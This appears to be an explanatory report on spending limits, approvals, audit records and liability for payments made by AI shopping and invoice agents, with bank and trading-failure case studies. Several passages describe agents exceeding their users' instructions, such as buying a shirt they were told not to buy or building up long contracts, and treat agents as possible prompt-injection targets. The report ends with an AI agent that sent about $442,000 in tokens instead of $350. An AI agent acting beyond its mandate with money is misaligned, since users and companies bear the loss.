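A shop can also enforce a limit at its own checkout. On 21 October 2026 Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which it planned to launch within a month. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer can register each AI assistant separately. The customer can either approve every purchase or let the assistant buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time.

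Walmart also launched Agent Gateway, through which assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse can search for products and complete purchases. Tabassum and Brown report in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* that these agents have no access to payment card data. An attacker who takes over such an agent therefore can't get the card number from Walmart and use it elsewhere.

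Walmart's terms also prohibit agents from going beyond the buyer's intent, according to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents*. Walmart's software can check whether an order exceeds $100, but it can't reliably tell whether the customer wanted a particular brand of coffee. The ban is therefore mostly advisory, although Walmart can block an agent after a breach and the customer can return the goods under the usual procedure.

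How much a $100 limit protects a customer depends on whether it applies to each order or to total spending over a period. If it applies to each order, the agent can spend $1,000 in ten orders. The limit also applies only at Walmart, so a customer who sets the same limit at ten shops has authorised the agent to spend $1,000 across them. If she has also given the agent her own Walmart password, it may be able to shop as her without using its own profile.

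### Banks that block outside agents

Banks and AI companies had a dispute in October 2026 because some customers had given their banking passwords to agents such as Muse. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that an agent that logs in this way has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. If a customer who can transfer $10,000 a day asks the agent to pay an $80 electricity bill, the bank will enforce only the $10,000 limit, because it has no record that the customer approved just $80.

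Several large American institutions responded by keeping outside agents away from money altogether.

| Institution | Restriction on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents may not act inside accounts | Share balances through approved data services |
| Citigroup | Agents may not log in or make transactions | Share limited data through approved providers |
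| Charles Schwab | The firm blocks unauthorised agents | Use a planned connection for balances and research |
| Bank of America | The bank restricts agents and wants a person to authorise money leaving an account | Share balances through approved connections |
| Wells Fargo | The bank may block particular tools | Use other agents at their own risk |

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) only reserves the right to restrict certain tools, and warns that the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. The National Law Review's opening lines list Wells Fargo among the banks that refuse agent logins, but the details it gives later do not support this.

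Read-only access is a simple hard limit. Schwab's planned connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. The standard does not itself prevent transfers, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab prevents them by giving the connection no permission to make them. A forged message could still trick the agent into revealing a balance, but the agent could not use this connection to send money.

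Banks that stop agents from logging in also have to block other routes, such as the phone. Some agents had reportedly phoned banks' call centres, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. An agent that can answer the security questions by phone can still ask for a transfer, even if the website blocks it. Banks also have to recognise agents before they can block them. The National Law Review describes an agent with the customer's password as indistinguishable from the customer, but a banking source told Reuters that banks typically detect and block such transactions. Both statements can't be right for every agent, so banks probably catch those that leave some technical trace and miss at least some of the others.

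Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's idle cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% interest to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping service, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The banks' decisions therefore don't show that outside agents have caused serious harm. The security concern is still reasonable, because a customer who shares her password gives the agent all the authority she has.

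The National Law Review suggests that banks consider an approved access route on which each agent has its own permissions and limits. A customer could then let an agent pay only the electricity company, up to $100 a month. US law on such access remains unsettled. A court stopped regulators from enforcing a 2024 open-banking rule that would have made banks share account data with services that customers authorise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now reconsidering the rule.

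### What the published figures count

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to the National Law Review. PYMNTS reports dozens of blocks a week for Muse alone. Both figures show that the block operates, but nobody can calculate what share of agents Schwab stops without knowing how many got through. Some of the blocked agents may also have been about to do what the customer wanted.

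Gulf News notes that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that banks described in October. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. This is mildly reassuring, but Muse had launched only in September, and customers may take weeks to notice a wrong payment or may not realise that an agent made it.

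Thoughtworks cites reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay handled 120 million purchases in one week through its conversational AI Pay. This volume shows that a payment company can run such purchases at a very large scale, with whatever checks it applies, but it isn't evidence that they are safe. The total is compatible with an error rate of one in a million, which would mean 120 errors a week, or one in ten thousand, which would mean 12,000.

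To judge the limits, an outsider would need to know what share of agents' payments a provider refuses, how many of those refusals were mistaken, and how much money customers lose on the payments that go through. The figures should be separate for each kind of purchase, because even an excellent record on $50 grocery orders would be little evidence of how well the limits work on €4,800 invoices, which attract different fraudsters.

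### Permission to spend and authority to buy

A payment can meet every card limit and still go beyond what the company authorised. PYMNTS gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. The agent then finds a cheaper quote from another seller. The price is within the spending limit, but the company has not agreed to buy from this seller, and it may have chosen the first one for its security or service.

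An agent's purchase can match the instruction and still be useless. The legal alert on Mondaq describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting all of the traveller's stated conditions but leaving her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never specified a longer connection because she assumed that any ticket the agent bought would be usable. A card issuer can't detect the problem from the airline's name and the price. The travel software could apply a minimum connection time, but somebody has to think of that rule first, and the next purchase may be useless for another reason.

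Limits on single payments also do not prevent commitments from building up. Thoughtworks argues that ten purchases, each permitted, may together make a company dependent on one supplier, spread sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts. It gives no data on how often this happens. As an example, suppose the invoice agent signs up for ten software services with ten listed suppliers, each at €400 a month. Every payment is below the €2,000 approval threshold, and the total of €4,000 is below the €20,000 daily limit. If each contract has a minimum term of 24 months, the agent has committed the company to paying €96,000.

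The company can catch this by limiting commitments as well as payments. Each contract would then count as €9,600, its cost over the full 24 months, and would go to a manager for approval. This check requires the contract's length. The agent could enter the length itself, but it might overlook a renewal clause, so a reliable check would use a contract that someone in procurement has already read and recorded. Thoughtworks similarly recommends standing permission for small, well-defined digital purchases and further checks for new suppliers, long contracts and sensitive data.

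In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. A call can establish that a supplier's bank details are genuine, but it won't reveal that the company already has three contracts for the same service unless the caller knows about them.

### What the card issuer knows about the €4,800 invoice

If the company pays the €4,800 invoice with a virtual card instead of a bank transfer, the changed account number on the invoice has no effect, because the merchant's bank decides where to send the money. A forger would need a merchant account, perhaps under a name that resembles the supplier's. At the moment of payment, the relevant facts are divided between the company and the card network and issuer.

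| Fact | Card network or issuer | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant's registered name and category | Yes | If the issuer passes them on |
| Earlier charges on this card | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier payment of the same invoice by bank transfer | No | Yes |
| Whether the company ordered the goods, and at what price | No | Yes |
| Whether the goods arrived | No | Once the warehouse records it |
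| Whether three charges of €1,600 belong to one invoice | No | Yes |
| Whether the contract renews automatically | No | If somebody has recorded it |
| Whether the real supplier sent the invoice | No | Only after checking with the supplier |

Some business card payments also carry a list of the items bought, but the issuer often receives the list only after approving the charge. Even a complete list would not show whether the company needed the items.

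The company can check its own records before the card is issued. Its software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse record, a check accountants call a three-way match. If they agree and a manager approves, the software requests a single-use card from the issuer that works only at that supplier, for €4,800 and for three days. The issuer doesn't need to know what the company ordered, because the card's limits already reflect it. If the supplier has delivered only half the order, the match fails and the software doesn't request a card. Someone in accounts then has to decide whether to pay half now or wait for the rest.

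## Records, disputes and who bears the loss

Suppose the €4,800 payment passes every check and still goes to a forger. The company must find out what went wrong and try to recover the money. If it can't recover it, the company, its bank and the agent's vendor may disagree about who bears the loss, and the outcome will depend largely on the records each of them kept. Gong lists what people need to establish after an agent has paid: who authorised the payment, which mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct what happened.

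### What an auditor needs

A bank statement shows only that the money left. To examine the agent's decision, an auditor needs records from before and after the payment.

| Record | For the €4,800 payment | What the auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Limits, approved suppliers, expiry date and the manager responsible | Did the agent have this authority, and who gave it? |
| Proposal | Payee, account number, amount and the invoice the agent read | What did the agent ask for, and on what basis? |
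| Rule version | The limits, supplier list and daily total at that moment | Which rules did the software apply? |
| Approval | The manager's name, the time and what her screen showed | What did she agree to? |
| Execution | The bank's reference, the account paid, the amount and the fees | Did the payment match the proposal? |
| Delivery | The warehouse's entry | Did the goods arrive? |
| Reconciliation | A comparison of invoice, bank statement and accounts | Does any difference remain open? |

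It is easy to lose track of which version of the rules applied to a payment. Suppose somebody changes the supplier's account number on Monday, the agent pays on Tuesday, and somebody restores the old number on Friday. An auditor who checks the payment against the current supplier file a month later will conclude that the software failed, even though it correctly applied the file as it stood on Tuesday.

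Gong and colleagues therefore store the inputs of each decision so that a separate program can rerun it and compare the results. In 48 test cases, the full design of their prototype filled all 13 record fields they had defined, and they could rerun every decision. The version that gave the agent direct access filled 38.5% of the fields, and they could rerun none of its decisions. The perfect score is unsurprising because they chose the fields to suit their own design, and they caution that a filled field may still contain false information.

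If every payment goes through the check, the auditor can rerun all the decisions instead of a sample. A payment that bypassed the check leaves no decision to rerun, so the auditor should start from the bank statement and look for the record behind each payment. If the statement lists 412 transfers and the payment service has records of 409, three bypassed the service. Publishing a fingerprint of each record on a blockchain would expose later alterations, but it would not reveal payments that were never recorded.

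Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the auditor's findings. When goods fail to arrive, Gong and colleagues want the record to show how long the problem has gone unresolved, when to escalate it, whether the company has set money aside, and who may write off the loss. Otherwise, the software could detect a missing delivery without anyone acting on it.

### When a payment matches a bad authorisation

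Suppose an employee updated the supplier file from the forged invoice and a manager then approved the payment. When the auditor reruns the decision, the software allows the payment again because the account number matches the file, the amount is within the limits, and the approval is genuine. The rerun proves that the payment matched its authorisation, but the authorisation was unsound because it relied on a false account number.

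The auditor has to look outside the decision record to find that out. She can check who changed the supplier file and on what evidence, and phone the supplier. Gong and colleagues likewise note that rerunning a decision shows that it followed the policy, but not that the policy was defensible.

Whether the payment order matched the approval affects both what has to be repaired and any dispute over the loss. If the manager approved €4,800 and the bank received an order for €8,400, the payment software needs fixing, and the company may have a claim against the software's supplier. If the order matched the approval exactly, the company has to change how it verifies bank details and will find it harder to blame anyone else.

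### What outsiders can see on a public blockchain

Anyone can inspect payments on a public blockchain, unlike a bank's private records. Gong and colleagues tested how much of the evidence an auditor needs is available from these payments. On 9 August 2026, they collected 1,700 recent transactions on the Base blockchain from 18 publicly listed addresses linked to x402, the protocol that lets software pay for online services. The addresses belong to facilitators, which submit payments to the blockchain for others.

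Of these transactions, 1,507 succeeded, and 1,193 met the researchers' rule for a likely x402 payment. The rule required a successful transfer of USDC, a digital token worth about one dollar, through a function that lets someone else submit a transfer the payer has signed. The 1,193 payments came from 173 addresses and went to 25. They totalled about $471, and the median payment was ten cents. One recipient received 61% of the payments.

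An outsider could use the ledger to verify the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, the order of the transactions, the period in which each authorisation was valid, and whether the transfer succeeded, without having to trust either party's accounts. However, the ledger did not show the mandate, any human approval, the rules applied before payment, what the payer bought or whether it arrived. It also did not show who controlled an address or whether an AI agent had started the payment.

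Gong and colleagues took at most two pages of recent activity for each address on a list maintained by volunteers, and one data request failed. The sample is not random, so the figures are weak evidence about typical x402 payments. The test does show which records a company has to keep elsewhere. A larger sample would probably give the same result, because the transaction format does not include the missing facts.

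### How the Agent Payments Protocol records authority

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to supply some of this missing evidence. Google later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In April 2026 the alliance began work on specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

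AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase between two signed mandates, one for the goods and one for the money.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | Buying particular goods | Paying for that purchase |
| What it records | The merchant's signed offer, with items and prices | Payee, amount, payment method and a fingerprint of the offer |
| Limits it can contain | Permitted merchants, items and quantities | Amount, total budget, permitted payees, frequency and dates |
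| Who checks it | The merchant | The provider of the payment credential, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Who signs the receipt | The merchant | The merchant's payment processor |

If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and approves both mandates. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she approves "open" mandates that contain only limits. The agent then completes them for a particular purchase and signs them with its own key. In both cases, she gives approval on a screen that no language model controls.

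In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates allow an agent to buy one pair of a particular sneaker from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs the offer. The agent completes and signs the Payment Mandate, then sends the open and completed versions to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The wallet verifies the signatures, checks that $199 is within the limit and releases a payment token.

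The agent then gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the offer is the one it signed and that the user permitted these shoes. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. The shop and the processor both return signed receipts. The wallet would have to refuse if the price were $210.

AP2 therefore contains hard limits as well as records, if the wallet and the shop follow the specification. Both must run the checks in ordinary software and refuse a purchase if they don't recognise one of the limits. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

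Repeated use of an open mandate is harder to control. An agent might present the same mandate to two shops at once, and neither shop would know about the other. AP2 forbids this and suggests that ordinary code on the agent's side check each mandate before signing. Wallets and networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification does not require them to. A wallet that does not count how often a mandate is used therefore relies on the agent's side to obey the rule.

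### A complete record does not name a payer

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits specific to the task and a check before each action.

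The article's headline goes too far in adding that Google's protocol, AP2, is "no help" when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. In Luitel's example, the agent uses a standing permission that the user may have given weeks earlier. Under AP2, the agent would need a signed mandate that covered the shirt, and a shop that followed the protocol would refuse the order without one. The agent could still buy the shirt if the user had left a broad mandate for clothes active.

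The criticism is stronger when a purchase satisfies every signed limit and the user still doesn't want it. Version 0.1 of AP2 included a table of disputes, presented as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but it listed the relevant evidence for each case and not who should pay. If the agent chose blue shoes instead of red and the user approved the final order, her signature showed that she had accepted blue. If the agent exceeded her budget without asking, comparing the mandate with the order showed the discrepancy. The designers left liability to each payment network's contracts.

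Version 0.2 does not fill this gap. It explains how to verify that mandates and receipts belong together, but leaves dispute resolution, storage and retrieval outside its scope. On accountability, the designers say that AP2 supplies evidence a card network can use to decide a dispute. This division of work is reasonable, since a technical standard can't rewrite the contracts between banks and shops, but it leaves open who will refund the user.

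Version 0.2 makes some disputes easier to resolve. In version 0.1, a user who would be absent signed the agent's understanding of her wishes, written in ordinary language. The open mandates in version 0.2 contain limits that software can compare with an order. If a $300 purchase goes through under a $200 limit, an investigator can identify who failed to make a required check. A wish such as "as close to the stage as possible" remains hard to check because none of the standard limits expresses it.

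Massar objects in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that users cannot start a return or dispute through AP2 without an agent. They can still complain directly to the shop or card issuer, but staff there need a way to find the mandates. Version 0.2 of AP2 says that automatic retrieval would be useful but leaves it for later.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a separate protocol for disputes between agents, based on the principle that valid cryptographic proof does not show that a party fulfilled the contract. The principle is correct, but Stone wrongly claims that all earlier designs assumed the opposite. AP2's first version already listed non-delivery after a valid mandate as a separate kind of dispute.

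American Express plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the customer's authenticated intent, according to the company's *The next generation of commerce*. Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the industry had not worked out what to do when the agent makes a mistake but the customer and merchant do not. He said American Express would back both, which would leave it with the loss unless it could recover the money from the agent's developer.

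Legislation may improve the records first. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. As Luitel points out, the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the companies in a transaction.

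### US law when an agent exceeds its instructions

US law already allocates much of the loss between customers and banks, though Congress did not write it for AI agents. The split depends on how the agent pays. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy a printer for at most $100, and it buys one for $300.

If the money comes directly from her bank account, Regulation E applies. According to the legal alert on Mondaq, when a consumer gives an agent her credentials to make payments, the law presumes that its transfers are authorised, even if they go beyond what she intended. She can end this presumption for future transfers by notifying the bank that the agent may no longer make payments, but it still applies to the $300 already spent.

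This is open to dispute because Regulation E refers to a "person" to whom the consumer gave access, and software is not a person. A bank could reply that the consumer gave access to the company operating the agent. The alert treats human and AI agents alike. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

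If the agent uses her credit card, Regulation Z limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to the alert, that definition is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent that places an ordinary order with a valid card may appear to the shop to have permission.

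A consumer who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If the card issuer upholds her complaint, the shop usually bears the loss, even if it sent exactly the printer the agent ordered. The alert warns that customers who merely regret a purchase have an incentive to make this complaint. A large shop can use its contract to pass the loss to the agent's platform, but a small one may lack the bargaining power.

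Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in nearly identical form, governs business transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. If the invoice company were American and its agent sent the forger's payment with the correct credential, the company would probably have no claim against the bank.

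Another condition in Section 4A-202 is that the bank must have complied with any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept. If the company and the bank have agreed in writing on a limit of $5,000 per transfer, and the bank executes an order for $8,000, the company has an argument that the bank should bear the loss. It has no such argument if the limit exists only in the agent's prompt.

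A customer who can't recover from the bank may still have a claim against the platform that provided the agent. The statutes don't settle that dispute, so the outcome depends on the contract and the facts, including what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The alert advises platforms to record what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and describes a checkbox or voice prompt as insufficient. If only the platform holds these records, the user has to get her evidence from the other side in the dispute.

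### How much an audit can recover

Proving who is liable is of little use if nobody can return the money. The payment method largely determines whether losses found in an audit can be recovered.

| Method | Who can return a completed payment | What this means for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The issuer, through a dispute with the merchant | It can often repair the loss if the customer complains in time |
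| Bank transfer | Usually the recipient or the recipient's bank | It has to find the error before the money moves on |
| Blockchain transfer | Usually only whoever controls the receiving address | It can explain the loss but rarely reverse it |

A company that pays by card can't assume it has a consumer's rights under Regulation Z. Its protection depends largely on its card agreement and the network's rules, which may not cover a purchase whose only problem is that the company didn't need it.

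The company can usually cancel a bank transfer that the bank hasn't yet executed, but an instant transfer leaves almost no time to do so. Once the bank has executed it, the company's bank can ask for the money back, but a fraudster may already have withdrawn it. Checking payments against the supplier file every evening is therefore much more useful than checking them at the end of the month. The company can also delay payments to changed accounts by a day, so that the check happens before the money leaves.

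An honest person who receives a blockchain payment by mistake can send it back, but a thief won't. The issuers of some tokens can freeze an address, but freezing it doesn't by itself return the tokens. Gong and colleagues warn that irreversible settlement leaves fewer ways to correct a valid but mistaken instruction, which software can repeat many times before anyone reviews it. In the earlier cost model, auditing an irreversible payment costs €1 and recovers nothing, though the model leaves out later losses that the audit helps to prevent.

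### What an audit does better than a check

An auditor can look for patterns that a check on one payment would miss. Suppose the agent pays 12 invoices of €1,900 in a year, each from a different listed supplier. Every payment is below the approval threshold, and no day's total is unusual. When the auditor sorts the year's payments by account number, she sees that all 12, totalling €22,800, went to the same account. The company can then add a rule that refuses any account number already registered to another supplier.

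An audit can also test whether the rules work well. If an unusual number of invoices fall just below a payment service's €2,000 threshold, somebody may be splitting larger invoices to avoid it. If the software blocked payments to 50 suppliers because their bank details had changed, and the auditor finds that 45 had really changed banks, the company needs a faster way to verify new accounts.

An audit after payment doesn't block legitimate business, so the auditor can use tests that would be too inaccurate for a hard limit. Suppose a test flags 100 of 10,000 payments and only five are improper. A hard limit based on that test would stop 95 proper payments to catch the five, whereas an auditor can examine all 100 while the suppliers still receive their money on time. She also learns which features distinguish the five from the other 95, and the company can use these to write a narrower rule.

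## Case reports: what happened when limits, approvals or checks failed

After a large loss, a regulator or court may publish a reconstruction of how the money was lost. The most thorough of these accounts concern trading software and bank staff, not AI agents, but they are useful here because they describe limits that failed to stop transactions and approvers who misunderstood what they were approving. Claims about what a different control would have achieved are mostly inference, because nobody can rerun the events with that control in place.

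### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from retail customers. Its routing program, SMARS, was supposed to divide each order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. A few days earlier, a technician had missed one of SMARS's eight servers when installing new code, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same switch as the old function, so orders meant for the new code started the old function there.

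The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers had received their shares.

Most of Knight's checks applied to orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 orders passed because there was nothing wrong with them. Knight had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. An account that collected unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw trades accumulating in the account on a monitoring screen that neither displayed the limits nor raised an alarm. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and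 staff generally did not read them.

SMARS made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Staff looked for the fault while the program was still connected to the market. One attempted repair made things worse, because removing the new code from the seven healthy servers caused them to run the old function too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

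Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed code and whether its capital limits automatically stopped orders.

A working hard limit would almost certainly have reduced the loss. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. But the account held trades from several sources, so a limit that low might often have halted legitimate business. A stop at $100 million would have triggered after about 40 seconds, and the loss would have been about $7 million if it grew in proportion to the positions.

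A better rule would have compared the number of shares SMARS had traded for each order with the number the customer wanted. The SEC gives such a comparison as an example of a control that Knight lacked. This rule should cause few false blocks, because no order requires more shares than the customer asked for. An invoice agent's equivalent rule could refuse any payment that would bring the total paid on an invoice above the amount due.

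Nobody could have approved Knight's millions of orders individually, but a second technician could have checked the installation. The SEC says a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. The check would probably have taken a few minutes each time Knight installed new code.

Knight had reviewed its controls a year earlier. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but this could not reveal missing controls. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not check whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. An earlier audit would have helped only if the auditor had asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

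### Citigroup's $444 billion basket, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the basket through the bank's systems.

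The trader checked the value on the screen before continuing. The price feed was unavailable, so the software had used −1 as the price and the field showed −58 million, which looked close enough to the expected figure. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

The order system had soft warnings and hard blocks, and a trader could dismiss only the soft warnings. It listed both in a single pop-up of 711 lines, with only 18 visible at a time. Sixty-five of the lines were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other British regulator that investigated. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. One of them applied to baskets above $100 million, but without the price feed it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. A final screen did show the value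 of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA's figures show how much each control stopped.

| Stage | Orders affected | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings in the order system | None stopped | $0 |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 stopped | $248 billion |
| Rejection on entry to the trading system | 7 stopped | $7 billion |
| Suspension during trading | 242 suspended | $163 billion |
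| Cancellation by the trader | 42 still active | $24.6 billion |
| Sales completed before cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket's value, but they applied to each stock separately. An order could pass if it was worth at most $2 billion and contained at most 200 million shares. The bank's limits did not check whether 349 such orders were reasonable together.

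The trading program sold only $1.4 billion of shares, partly because it spread its sales over the day. This gave the trader time to notice an unexpected position and cancel the orders about 14 minutes after trading began. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

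The bank lost $48 million. Several European share indices also fell sharply for a few minutes, though the FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales. The two regulators later fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion and lowered the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. It also introduced a hard block on orders that were too large relative to a stock's usual trading volume. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far, and the bank lowered the threshold for this from 15% back to 5%. It had raised the threshold in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

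The FCA concludes that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013. A $4 billion limit would probably have interfered little with ordinary business, because it is about 70 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. But a limit that high wouldn't catch smaller mistakes. A trader who typed one zero too many would sell $580 million of shares, which is still far below the limit.

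The new limit for each stock would not have been enough either, because the 291 orders that passed the original hard blocks could still have totalled almost $73 billion at $250 million each.

A clearer warning might have stopped the trader, but the final screen already showed a figure more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Habit may partly explain the mistake. In a November 2020 incident that looks like approval fatigue, another trader had closed a pop-up warning and said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Having a second person independently enter the intended value would probably have caught the mistake, but it would also have delayed each hedge while prices moved.

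In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft warnings were appropriate. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls. An earlier audit would therefore have made little difference unless managers had acted on it sooner.

Citigroup also had trouble keeping existing controls in place. From January 2020 to February 2021, traders made about 985 unapproved changes to the maximum value in a price-quoting system, and 31 of these changes raised the maximum. The traders did not know that they needed approval.

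In January 2021 a Citigroup business asked engineers to turn off some checks that duplicated others earlier in the process. A software bug also turned off a check for duplicate orders and two other controls. Four months later, the system generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 per second. Removing a redundant check can be sensible, but the bank needed to test afterwards whether the remaining checks still stopped a bad order. A review commissioned after the 2022 incident found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following trades from one to the next.

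### Citibank's Revlon payment, August 2020

Citibank, another part of the same group, administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting money from Revlon and passing it on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent them the full principal out of its own money, nearly $900 million in total.

Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 district court opinion explains how this happened. To make the payment, staff had to enter it in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required completing three fields, but they completed only one. Citibank's procedure required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it, and all three people believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would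 leave the bank, but did not show how much. Since the interest was meant to leave the bank, the warning would also have been true of a correct payment.

More approvers would not necessarily have helped. If three reviewers each independently caught 70% of mistakes, only 2.7% would get past all of them. But the three reviewers in this case shared the same misunderstanding, so the second and third reviews added almost no protection.

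Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). In February 2021 the district court let them keep it under a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which can protect a creditor who is paid a genuine debt by mistake.

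The Second Circuit vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022 in *Citibank v. Brigade*. It did so because the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked whether the payment was a mistake, and because the loan was not yet due, as Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agent’s Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders* explains. The court also noted that returning the money would leave the lenders with exactly what they had contracted for, in a passage quoted in Kelley Drye's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known*. Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

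The final loss was therefore much smaller than the district court's ruling had suggested, but Citibank spent more than two years in dispute over $500 million. After that ruling, banks and lenders began adding "erroneous payment" clauses to their loan agreements. These clauses can make a mistaken payment easier to recover, but they don't prevent one. A company could ask its regular suppliers to agree to a similar clause, though a forger would ignore it.

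A hard limit that compared the outgoing payment with either the interest due or the money Revlon had supplied would probably have stopped the transfer, which was more than 100 times the interest. It would also block genuine early repayments until somebody had recorded the borrower's notice or the incoming money. These repayments are large and usually planned, so a short delay seems reasonable.

The approval step could also have been improved without adding another person. A screen that showed "$894 million will leave the bank; interest due: $7.8 million" would probably have alerted at least one of the three people to the mistake. An audit the next morning was too late to prevent the transfer. An earlier audit of the software might have revealed that staff could easily misunderstand the three fields, but only if the auditor had watched them use it or tried such a payment.

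### Errors by AI agents

Few public reports describe in comparable detail an AI agent that misdirected money through its own error. A 2026 report about an agent called Lobstar Wilde comes close, although it relies on social media posts and blockchain data rather than an investigation. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, created the agent, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet and X account.

A user asked a cryptocurrency AI agent for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth about $350, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent instead sent 53 million Lobstar tokens, about 5% of the total supply, according to *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350 в токенах Lobstar*, a Russian-language article on the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua. The article mentions no wallet limit or approval step.

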